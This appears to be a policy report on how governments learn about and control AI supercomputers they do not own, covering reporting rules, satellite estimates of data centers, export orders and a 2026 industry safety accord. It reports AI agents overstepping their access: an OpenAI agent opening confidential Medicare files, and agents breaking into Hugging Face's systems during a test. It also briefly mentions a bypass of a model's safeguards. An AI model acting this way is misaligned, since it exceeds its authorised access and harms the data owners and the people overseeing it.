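The choice of number format determines whether the earlier Colossus, the largest company machine on public record when Commerce proposed its rule, met the reporting threshold. In 16-bit arithmetic, it would have fallen about 1% short. The format makes no difference for El Capitan or the Colossus of March 2025. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters.

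Whether El Capitan passes the threshold in 8-bit arithmetic depends on whether its speed is calculated with sparsity, a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation. Chip makers often advertise speeds that assume sparsity. Epoch AI notes that NVIDIA's figures normally include it and are double the speed that applies to most uses. With the same doubling, El Capitan would reach about 1.8 × 10^20 and pass the threshold. The executive order didn't mention sparsity, but the proposed rule excluded it.

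By late 2026 the threshold would have been low compared with the largest systems. Colossus 2 has 11 times the threshold's computing power in 16-bit arithmetic and 22 times in 8-bit. The order required Commerce to update its definitions regularly, so the department would have had to choose between raising the threshold to track only the largest systems and keeping it low enough to cover systems as powerful as the largest of 2024.

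### Reporting duties in December 2026

No federal law has since restored a general duty to report AI clusters. Several other rules provide some information about them, though most were written to gather information about electricity or model safety.

| Rule | Status | Cluster size | Owner | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy reporting for data centers | In force | Power, but not chips | Yes | No |
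| EU AI Act | In force for general-purpose models | Only indirectly | Names the model's developer | Training of the model |
| California's frontier AI law | In force | No | Names the model's developer | Risk assessments and serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | No | Names the model's developer | Safety plans and incidents |
| US federal pilot surveys | Voluntary | Power and some server data | Names the operator | No |
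| US federal annual survey | Proposed for 2027 | Power | Probably | No |

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive applies to data centers whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. Each reports its owner, operator, location, installed power, and energy and water use every year. The authorities get figures for individual sites, but the public sees only totals. Even the authorities can't tell from a site's power alone whether it holds AI chips or ordinary servers.

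Under the EU AI Act, a developer has to notify the European Commission when a model's training reaches 10^25 operations. The developer must also keep technical documentation that the Commission's AI Office can request, including the computation used, the training time and the energy consumed. The Act doesn't specifically require developers to report where the cluster is, how many chips it has or who owns it.

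A regulator could still estimate the size of the cluster. Suppose that a developer reports a training run of 10^27 operations that took 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. If the chips ran at 40% of their peak, their combined peak was:

10^27 ÷ (7.8 × 10^6 × 0.4) ≈ 3.2 × 10^20 operations per second

That is about 325,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic. The calculation covers only the chips used for that run, and they may have been at several sites.

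California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act covers developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations. The biggest developers must publish their safety frameworks and send summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the state. Developers must also report certain serious incidents, but the law does not require them to list their clusters.

The planned federal survey of data centers is about electricity. In March 2026 the Energy Information Administration, the statistics agency of the Department of Energy, began three pilot studies of data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the area around Washington, DC. The agency had identified 196 companies and would ask each about the energy sources, electricity use, servers, and other features of at least one site (EIA 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and other senators had asked for a mandatory annual survey,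 but answers to the pilots were voluntary because of the type of clearance the agency had used, according to a letter to Warren from the Department of Energy (2026).

The agency proposed an annual survey on 27 November. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) reports that it would cover data centers of 1 megawatt or more, with about 1,400 filers, and that the public can comment until 26 January 2027. At the efficiency of the Abilene site, 1 megawatt supports fewer than 900 H100-equivalents, so every very large AI site would be far above the minimum. Until such a survey exists, even total electricity use is an estimate. A study described in The Vanguard USA's *Study* estimated that 403 large American data centers used 82 terawatt-hours in a year, with a range of 68 to 99.

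Grid regulators may learn about the largest sites through their electricity use. 商傳媒's *美國擬普查資料中心用電 規模逾 1 百萬瓦設施全納管* (2026) reports that the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has approved a plan under which utilities must list customers that use 50 megawatts or more. A 50-megawatt site as efficient as Abilene would hold about 43,000 H100-equivalents, which is close to the old reporting threshold when measured in 8-bit arithmetic. The list could therefore cover many of the machines above that threshold. It would also include ordinary data centers and factories, and it could miss sites with their own power plants.

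### Estimating a site from its cooling equipment

Governments can also use the same methods as outsiders. Epoch AI's Frontier Data Centers Hub is the most detailed public example. It covered 13 American sites at launch, according to *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and 96 sites worldwide by late November 2026.

The method depends on the fact that nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, which the building has to get rid of. Epoch AI works in five steps:

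1. It finds possible sites through news, company announcements, permits and earlier research. When it knows only the county, it searches satellite images for cleared land and familiar types of building.
2. It checks the images for the three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.
3. It identifies the type of cooling unit, counts the units and their fans, and estimates their capacity from the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. Dividing total cooling capacity by an allowance for heat from other equipment gives the power of the computing hardware.
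4. It works out which chips the site probably has from what the owner was buying about a quarter earlier. The power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, then gives the number of chips.
5. It multiplies that number by the peak 8-bit speed of one chip and compares the results with permits, company statements and other evidence.

At a Google building in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. Its model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, and a permit listed a water flow that converts to about 212 megawatts. Other checks have matched less closely. Where Epoch AI had another estimate for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of that estimate.

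The OpenAI site in Abilene is better documented than most, but its entry still includes some guesswork. Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power each building needs, from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147, of which about 103 is for computing hardware. According to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate*, the developer, Crusoe, disclosed that each building would have 50,000 NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs. Each GPU has about 2.5 times the performance of an H100, which gives about 127,000 H100-equivalents per building and 1.02 million for all eight.

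The highest of the six power estimates would raise the site's total by 29%, and the lowest would reduce it by 5%. The computing estimate is more certain because it starts from a published number of chips. At a site where Epoch AI has to infer the number of chips from the power, an error in the power estimate carries over into the computing estimate.

At Abilene, the most uncertain detail was when each building started operating. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* dates the first building's start to September 2025, partly because a satellite image showed cars parked neatly beside it, while trucks and construction equipment still stood beside the second. The third and fourth buildings looked complete in March 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that they would be running by 1 April.

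On 22 April Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 megawatts were operational, enough for only two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records that Epoch moved its date for the next two buildings to late May. For three weeks, Epoch's estimate of the site's working capacity had been twice what Oracle's post implied.

In September Oracle told investors that it had delivered six buildings at Abilene with 618 megawatts, which matches Epoch AI's figure of 103 megawatts per building. Oracle gave no date for the site's other two buildings. Epoch AI counts them as running from 1 November because an earlier building took about seven months from a similar stage of construction. A quarter of Abilene's listed capacity therefore depends on that comparison. Without those two buildings, the site would have about 764,000 H100-equivalents and rank fourth in the world by computing power instead of second.

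Foreign governments can apply the same method to China, where they have fewer documents to check the images against. In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI judges whether buildings at Huawei's site in Horinger are running by looking for cars parked outside, water vapor above the cooling towers, and colored streaks in the images that indicate moving fans. To estimate the number of chips in some buildings, it has to rely on a reported server-rack occupancy rate of about 76% for the whole district.

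### What satellite images miss

Epoch AI may never look closely at a site that nobody reports. It thinks it is most likely to miss data centers below 100 megawatts, which could together hold a lot of computing power. It estimates its current coverage at 45%, with a plausible range of 30% to 78%.

Some large buildings are hard to measure even when their location is known. Amazon's standard design can hold tens of thousands of AI chips with no obvious fans outside. Misidentifying equipment can also cause large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size.

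An image may not even show whether a building is used for AI. In April 2026, Epoch AI removed six buildings from its estimate for Meta's Prometheus site after an industry expert who knew the project said they were not part of the AI system being counted. This lowered the estimate of the site's planned capacity from 1.2 million to 1.0 million H100-equivalents. Better images might not have revealed the mistake.

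The users are even harder to identify. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who is using a data center or how much of its capacity they have, because contracts between cloud companies and AI developers are often secret. Satellite images could not have shown that Anthropic was renting Colossus 1, because the site would look much the same whichever company's models it was running.

### Knowing the machine without knowing the work

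An incident in Australia shows how little a government can learn about what AI systems do by knowing about the hardware they run on. In August 2026 OpenAI learned that one of its agents, an AI program that carries out tasks on its own, had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, according to reports by SBS News in September and The Straits Times in October. The government therefore heard from OpenAI 10 to 40 days after the company found out.

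Australia could have known the exact size and location of every data center that OpenAI uses without learning that an agent was reading confidential files, because doing so doesn't take unusual amounts of power or cooling. A quarterly cluster report under the American proposal would not have shown it either. The proposal let the Bureau of Industry and Security ask developers about safety risks, but its thresholds applied to building clusters and training models, and an agent can cause problems long after training ends.

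The owner of the chips may have known no more about the incident than the government did. OpenAI rents much of its computing power, and a cloud provider such as Oracle does not normally monitor what its customers' programs do. To find an incident like this, someone has to keep records of the agent's actions and examine them. A government laboratory can require that of everyone who uses its machines, but on a company's machines, the government depends on the developer to do it and report what it finds.

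Current law is of limited help. Most incidents that developers must report under California's law involve death, injury or catastrophic harm, so opening confidential files might not qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California, not to Australia.

### Would compulsory reports be worth it?

Governments would gain least from reports that only locate the largest sites, because Epoch AI has already found many of them and its estimates are public. Reports on medium-sized sites would add more, because Epoch AI's coverage is weaker below 100 megawatts. At Abilene's efficiency, a site would reach the old reporting threshold of 10^20 operations per second, measured in 8-bit arithmetic, at about 58 megawatts, well below that level.

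Reporting requirements would add most to what governments know about who rents the machines and what they run on them, since outsiders have little information about either. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses computing power without something like a "Know Your Customer" scheme, which requires suppliers to identify their customers. Executive Order 14110 had told the Commerce Department to propose rules that would have done part of this. American cloud companies would have had to report foreign customers who used their machines to train large models with potential for cyberattacks.

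Companies object that such reports would expose commercial secrets. Texas provides a test of this objection because its grid operator, ERCOT, asked for information first and for permission to publish it later. ERCOT sent more than 250 questions to over 400 data center projects, and 95% responded, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). But by early December only six projects were willing to let ERCOT publish their individual answers. Developers seem far more reluctant to share information with the public, which includes their competitors, than with the state.

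The American proposal would have treated all answers as confidential, and the Defense Production Act forbids publishing them unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defense. Confidentiality addresses much of the commercial objection, but it also means researchers and other countries would learn nothing from the reports.

Security is a harder problem. The Bureau of Industry and Security called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A single collection of every leading developer's plans and security measures would be an obvious target for spies. Locations seem less of a worry, at least for the largest sites, because satellite images already reveal them, but they still matter to the companies. ERCOT thought developers might be refusing publication partly to avoid giving exact coordinates, and it now plans to name only the county.

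Reporting would cost companies of this size little. The bureau estimated that its reports would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, about the work of two or three full-time employees. Even at $200 an hour, that is $1 million a year, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of $31 billion for Abilene alone. The federal energy survey would be a heavier burden on small operators, since its threshold is only 1 megawatt.

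A more serious weakness is that reports can be wrong or out of date. Satellite images can be used to check a site's size, and Oracle's statements corrected an Epoch AI estimate based partly on such images. Workloads have no comparable outside check, and they can change faster than the reports. Colossus 1 could change tenants between quarterly reports because its notice period is 90 days.

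## What power do governments have over systems they do not own?

A government that knows what a company is running on its chips still needs a way to change it. It can give instructions on a machine it owns, but on a company's machine it has to use the law or withhold something the company needs, such as chips, electricity or contracts. In June 2026 the US government used one of these powers to take two leading AI models offline worldwide within hours. But governments can use these powers to stop work much more easily than to direct it, and a few countries hold most of them.

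### Owners, regulators and bargaining partners

An owner that also runs its supercomputer, as government laboratories usually do, decides who gets time on it, what they use it for and when they have to stop.

A regulator sets rules for computers that other people own and punishes those who break the rules. Unlike an owner, it can cover every company at once, but it needs a law that applies to the case and usually some evidence. It can forbid a training run more easily than it can order one. For example, ordinary regulation would not make SpaceX give climate scientists a month of computing time on Colossus 2.

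Governments can also bargain with companies, because they buy AI services, invest in companies, lease out land and approve connections to the electricity grid. They can refuse any of these unless the company agrees to something in return. How much they can ask for depends on how much the company needs what they offer and whether it can get it elsewhere.

### Does falling ownership mean falling power?

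Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of company ownership: academics have less access to the largest machines, and governments know less about AI development. A broader argument is that governments are losing power altogether. Written out, it goes like this:

1. Companies own a growing share of the world's AI supercomputers.
2. Whoever owns an AI supercomputer controls what it does.
3. Control over what these machines do is an important source of power.
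4. Governments have no other way to get comparable control.
5. So governments are losing power to companies.

The evidence for the first premise is strong, at least up to 2025. The third premise is plausible if AI turns out to be close to as important as the spending on it implies.

The owner of a supercomputer doesn't always control how it is used. At Colossus 1, the tenant, Anthropic, decides what the chips do, and SpaceX's main power as owner is that it can end the contract. Owning the chips also doesn't give anyone the model, so a government that bought Colossus 1 would have no right to run Claude on it.

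Most of the disagreement is about the fourth premise. The argument also assumes that owning the largest machines used to give governments power over companies, which is doubtful. Owning Summit in 2019 gave the US government the world's best machine for its own research, but no say over what Google did with its TPUs. The government has since lost that research advantage, which matters, but it did not lose authority over companies as a result.

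### Why computing is easier to control than code

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the main case against the fourth premise. AI developers need data, algorithms and computing power, and the paper argues for four reasons that computing power is the easiest of the three for a government to control.

"Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" identifies four properties of computing power that help governments regulate AI. Computing power is detectable because training a leading model takes thousands of chips and a lot of electricity. It is excludable because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, if necessary by unplugging it. It is quantifiable because chips have known speeds and an inspector can count them. Its supply is also concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced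 AI chips, using lithography machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces, and NVIDIA had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs when the paper appeared.

Published code is much harder to control because anyone can copy it at almost no cost. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed.

Excludability is the property most like ownership, but it gives governments only limited help. As Sastry and colleagues explain, the power to exclude others from using a chip belongs to whoever possesses it, usually a company. A government can either order the company to act or keep chips from reaching it. An order requires legal authority, and blocking deliveries does not affect the chips already in Memphis or Abilene.

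Some of the paper's proposals would give governments more direct power over these systems. One is to build controls into chips so that someone could restrict them remotely. Another would require several parties to agree before a risky training run could start. The paper offers these as ideas to explore, and its authors disagree about which would be desirable. Some proposals need fundamental research first, according to the paper.

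Control over computing is also less useful once a model exists. Training takes a large cluster, but one copy of the finished model can run on relatively few chips. Anyone who steals or downloads the weights can run the model on hardware that no regulator monitors.

Heim and Pilz both helped write *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which measured the shift to company ownership. Both have also argued that governments can do something about it, Pilz as a co-author of the Sastry paper.

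### Working through the cloud companies

AI developers rent many of the largest machines, so a government can often act through the company that runs the machine as well as the one that uses it. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that computing providers act as go-betweens for regulators, as banks do under money-laundering rules and airlines do under security rules. Providers would protect models from theft, record each customer's computing use, check what customers tell the government, and cut off those who break the rules. Under this proposal, Oracle would keep records on OpenAI at Abilene and, in an extreme case, disconnect it.

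The paper argues that providers could already do much of this. From billing records and basic technical data, they can probably work out whether a customer is training a large model or running a finished one, and how much computing it has used. But they can't tell what data the customer is training on, or whether it ran a particular safety test, without access to its code and data. So Oracle could help enforce a limit on the size of training runs, but not a rule about safety tests.

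The scheme works best when the provider and the developer are separate companies. Google trains its models on its own chips, and Meta has its own clusters. Heim and colleagues want the same rules to cover companies that supply their own computing, but those companies would then be reporting on themselves.

Even separate companies have mixed motives. If SpaceX disconnected Anthropic, it would lose $1.25 billion a month. But Anthropic competes with SpaceX's own AI business, so SpaceX might be too willing to find a violation.

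Heim and colleagues also warn that AI work could move to countries with looser rules unless many governments adopt the scheme. Executive Order 14110 had made a small start on the scheme in the United States.

### What each lever reaches

Governments have used or considered tools that affect the chips, the models that run on them, or the company as a whole.

| Lever | Recent case | What it reaches | Main gap |
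|---|---|---|---|
| Chip export controls | US limits on sales to China | Hardware | Chips already delivered, and sales at home |
| Grid approvals | Texas pause, August 2026 | Hardware | Sites that already have power |
| Emergency powers | US Defense Production Act | Hardware and firm | Unclear how far they stretch |
| Export order on a model | US order to Anthropic, June 2026 | Model | Doubtful legal basis |
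| Market regulation | EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Model and firm | Models kept out of Europe |
| Government contracts | US dispute with Anthropic | Firm | Companies with many other customers |
| Shareholding | Proposed federal stakes, June 2026 | Firm | Machines that the firm rents |

### Chips and electricity

The United States has used its position in the chip supply chain mainly against China. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates that China's production of AI chips in 2025 was only 1–4% of America's. China therefore can't easily replace the chips it isn't allowed to buy, although smugglers supply some of them.

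Pilz and colleagues point out that Washington could use the same power against friendly governments, refusing chips to state-backed projects in countries such as France or Saudi Arabia if they threatened American dominance. A Biden administration rule set conditions on chip exports to countries that were not close allies. President Trump announced in May 2025 that he would rescind it, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Orders Anthropic to Suspend Top AI Models*.

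Export controls don't limit what American companies install at home, so they don't cover the three largest sites on record, which are in Indiana, Tennessee and Texas.

Grid approvals affect sites at home. In August 2026, Texas paused approvals for data centers to connect to its grid, according to KUT News. The Carnegie paper's financial model shows why this is a serious threat. It estimates how various changes would affect the value of a typical 100-megawatt American data center, which is worth about $10 billion over its life.

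| Change | Loss of value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity at twice the price | $441 million |
| Loss of typical state tax breaks | $338 million |
| Three-month delay | $178 million |
| Moderate tariffs on servers | $172 million |

If the loss grows in proportion to power, a year's delay would have cost the owners and users of the Abilene site about $4.5 billion. The researchers built the model mainly on public data and trust its overall pattern more than any single figure.

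Companies can bypass the grid by generating their own electricity, which can open a site a year or more earlier. xAI used about 460 megawatts of gas turbines at Colossus. But GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine manufacturers, has sold all it can make through 2028, and sites that need gigawatts are hard to run this way. A pause in grid approvals therefore delays some new sites and makes others more expensive. It doesn't affect machines that already have power, and it is a crude way to control AI because dangerous and harmless training runs need the same connection.

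Companies can also build elsewhere. In the Carnegie model, the United States and the United Arab Emirates are the two most attractive of ten countries, but a one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India. American developers already look for states with favorable rules.

A company's threat to leave is most credible before construction starts. Once the company has spent billions on a site, the host government can more easily regulate it, inspect it and negotiate with it, according to the Carnegie paper. But chips go out of date within a few years, and an unhappy owner can put their replacements in another country.

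### Turning off a model

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of its Mythos 5 model with extra safeguards for public use. Three days later the Commerce Department sent Anthropic an export control order. The order covered all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to *Anthropic disables Fable 5, Mythos 5 after US directive* (Aydoğan Ağlarcı, 2026). Anthropic turned off both models for everyone.

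The government believed that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic said officials had described the problem only verbally. The company understood the method to be asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws, which other companies' models could also do.

On 26 June the department allowed a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers to use Mythos 5 again, according to Fortune (2026). The department lifted the remaining restrictions four days later. By then, Anthropic had promised to address the security risks and work with the government on standards for future models.

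In *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, Ghaffary and Eastland call this the government's most significant intervention so far in an AI company's operations. LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access* notes that American export controls had for years focused on chips and the tools for making them.

The order is the best evidence against the fourth premise. The Commerce Department got the two models turned off the same day, even though it didn't own the chips that ran them, so legal powers aren't always slow. But the order affected only those two models, and Anthropic kept its chips and went on serving its other models.

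It is less clear that the government could rely on this power again, because the order raised doubts about whether export controls can legally cover access to a model. Anthropic complied and negotiated, which left the legal question unresolved.

The government also needed a company's help to find the problem. According to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026), the government said a trusted partner had discovered the weakness, and CNN identified the partner as Amazon. Amazon supplies Anthropic with computing power, so its role somewhat resembles the one Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to play. But nothing suggests that Amazon learned of the weakness from its data-center records.

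Critics objected mostly to how the government made the decision. Anthropic said it wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, agreed that the government needs this power and said it must be free of "impulse and political favoritism".

The administration then got a similar result from OpenAI just by asking. OpenAI first released its GPT-5.6 Sol model only to partners the administration approved, but warned that this kind of oversight should not become the long-term default.

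The European Union's powers are slower but have a clearer legal basis. The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the European Commission could enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models from 2 August, two years after the Act became law. The Commission can demand documents, test a model, and require its developer to restrict it or withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, slightly more than Anthropic pays SpaceX each month.

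These rules apply to any model on the European market, wherever its chips are. The EU hosts only about 5% of the world's AI computing power, so its leverage comes from its customers. A developer can avoid the rules by keeping a model out of Europe, but it then loses sales there.

### Emergency powers, contracts and shares

The Biden administration used the Defense Production Act to collect information about AI models, but the act also grants stronger powers. It lets a president allocate materials, services and facilities, and require companies to put national defense contracts ahead of other work.

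A president might use these powers to claim time on a company's AI supercomputer. That would come closer than any other government power to the owner's right to decide who uses the machine. It is unclear how far the courts would allow this, or whether the act could justify stopping a training run because it was dangerous. Most of the act also expires from time to time unless Congress renews it.

The government has had less influence as a customer. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. President Trump told federal agencies to cut ties with the company, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, a label normally associated with foreign threats. Anthropic responded with two lawsuits. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in its latest funding round, so it could probably survive without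 the government's business.

The government also needs the companies. US agencies were among the first users to get Mythos 5 back in June, and many agencies will depend on Amazon if it builds its planned government cloud. A government that uses a company's models to defend its networks can't cut the company off without weakening their defense.

Owning shares in an AI company would give a government influence over it. In June 2026, President Trump confirmed that officials were considering federal stakes in AI companies. Under one plan, OpenAI would donate shares to finance a fund for American households (Deutscher, 2026, *US government could take stakes in major AI companies*). Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the government take 50% of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic.

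The control a government gets from owning shares in a company depends heavily on the size of its stake. The government was already due to get about 1% of the chip manufacturer GlobalFoundries in return for a grant, but a stake that small brings in money and very little control. With half of the voting shares, it could strongly influence what a company trains and when it stops. It would also profit from the companies it is supposed to regulate, which might make it less willing to slow them down.

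Even a majority stake in OpenAI would not make the government an owner of the chips at Abilene, because OpenAI rents them.

### The 2026 accord and the companies' own pauses

The Trump administration chose a voluntary agreement over new rules. On 29 September 2026, the president and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the president's preferred term for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of checks. Each company will monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an outside auditor, and put an independent committee of its board in charge of oversight.

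The accord creates no legal duties, and the president said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord doesn't provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A presidential order in June had set up government reviews of the most advanced models before release, but those are voluntary too, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains.

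The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by the end of December 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls by the end of January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. The White House can embarrass companies that miss these dates, but the accord gives it no power to punish them.

Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle did not sign the accord, although they own much of the hardware that AI developers rent. The accord covers the signatories' models, so it doesn't use cloud providers as a check on their customers.

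Some companies had already gone further on their own. Axios reported in August that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test, and that OpenAI had then paused part of its training for two weeks. In September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models because of further incidents. Anthropic wrote in August that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

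These pauses stopped work, which the accord does not require. But the companies decided when to pause, what work to include and when to start again, and outsiders had no good way to check.

If the government had owned the machines and run the training itself, it could have stopped all work on them as soon as it learned of the attack on Hugging Face. It could have kept the agents' records, let outside researchers examine them, and decided which tests the models had to pass before training resumed. In the meantime, it could have let university scientists use the chips.

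If it had only rented the chips to OpenAI, it would have had far less control. Like Oracle, it could have disconnected them if the contract allowed it, but it wouldn't normally have seen what the agents were doing.

A government owner wouldn't necessarily have been more cautious than a company. Governments also want powerful models, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that a close international race would press democracies to cut corners on safety. Pausing training on government machines also wouldn't have affected training anywhere else. To pause the whole industry, a government would need a law that applied to every company, and it could pass one without owning any chips.

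### Hosts, suppliers and everyone else

A government's power over AI supercomputers depends largely on whether it hosts them or controls part of the chip supply. Only 32 countries host data centers for advanced AI, according to an Oxford analysis cited in ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025).

The United States has by far the strongest position because it hosts about three-quarters of the world's AI computing power, its companies design most of the chips, and most leading developers are American.

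Other hosts have weaker powers. They can tax a data center, inspect it, and require companies to work with local partners or keep data in the country. But according to the Carnegie paper, a data center built by Microsoft in Kenya would still be largely foreign-operated. Kenya would not automatically control the models running there, which would soon fall behind without updates from abroad.

A host can also threaten to shut a site down. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think that even a single-digit percentage of the world's computing capacity could give a country or group of countries power like that of oil exporters, if the threat were credible. That seems optimistic for most hosts. After one shutdown, companies would probably build elsewhere, and the United States might refuse to supply chips for a replacement.

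Hosting also carries military risks. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

The Netherlands has influence without being an important host. New data centers there wait up to ten years for a grid connection, but chip manufacturers everywhere depend on the Dutch company ASML. China has a similar hold over some raw materials. It has about 90% of the world's capacity to refine rare earths, which chips and data centers require, and it has already restricted exports, according to Just Security. Restricting supplies can slow the construction of new systems, but existing ones keep running.

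Most countries neither host large systems nor control an important part of the supply. According to the Carnegie paper, even some rich American allies, including Australia and Italy, have no major AI chip site on public record.

The United Kingdom has AI supercomputers, but they didn't help it in June, when the American order cut off British customers along with everyone else. Kanishka Narayan, the UK minister for AI and online safety, said the episode raised the question of technological sovereignty and pointed to a £1.1 billion government investment in AI chips, according to am.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026). More British chips would not have restored access to Anthropic's Fable 5, because the company holds the weights. They would help only if Britain also had a good model to run on them, either its own or one whose weights anyone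 could download.

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise democracies to attract more data centers by speeding up permits and grid connections rather than by offering subsidies. A government that can shorten the wait can ask companies for something in return, such as clean energy or investment in the grid. It could presumably ask for safety inspections too. But if many countries offer fast approval, each will have less bargaining power.

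The paper also calls for the United States and its allies to form a loose coalition to build AI infrastructure together, since even the United States may run short of electricity and public support. The coalition would still depend heavily on Washington. The paper calls allies' worries about American reliability "understandable", and the June order made no exception for allies.

The Paris Peace Forum's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that mid-sized economies pool their computing power, researchers and data to develop competitive models of their own. No single foreign government could then turn those models off. The countries would still have to buy chips to train the models, and most of the best chips come from American companies.
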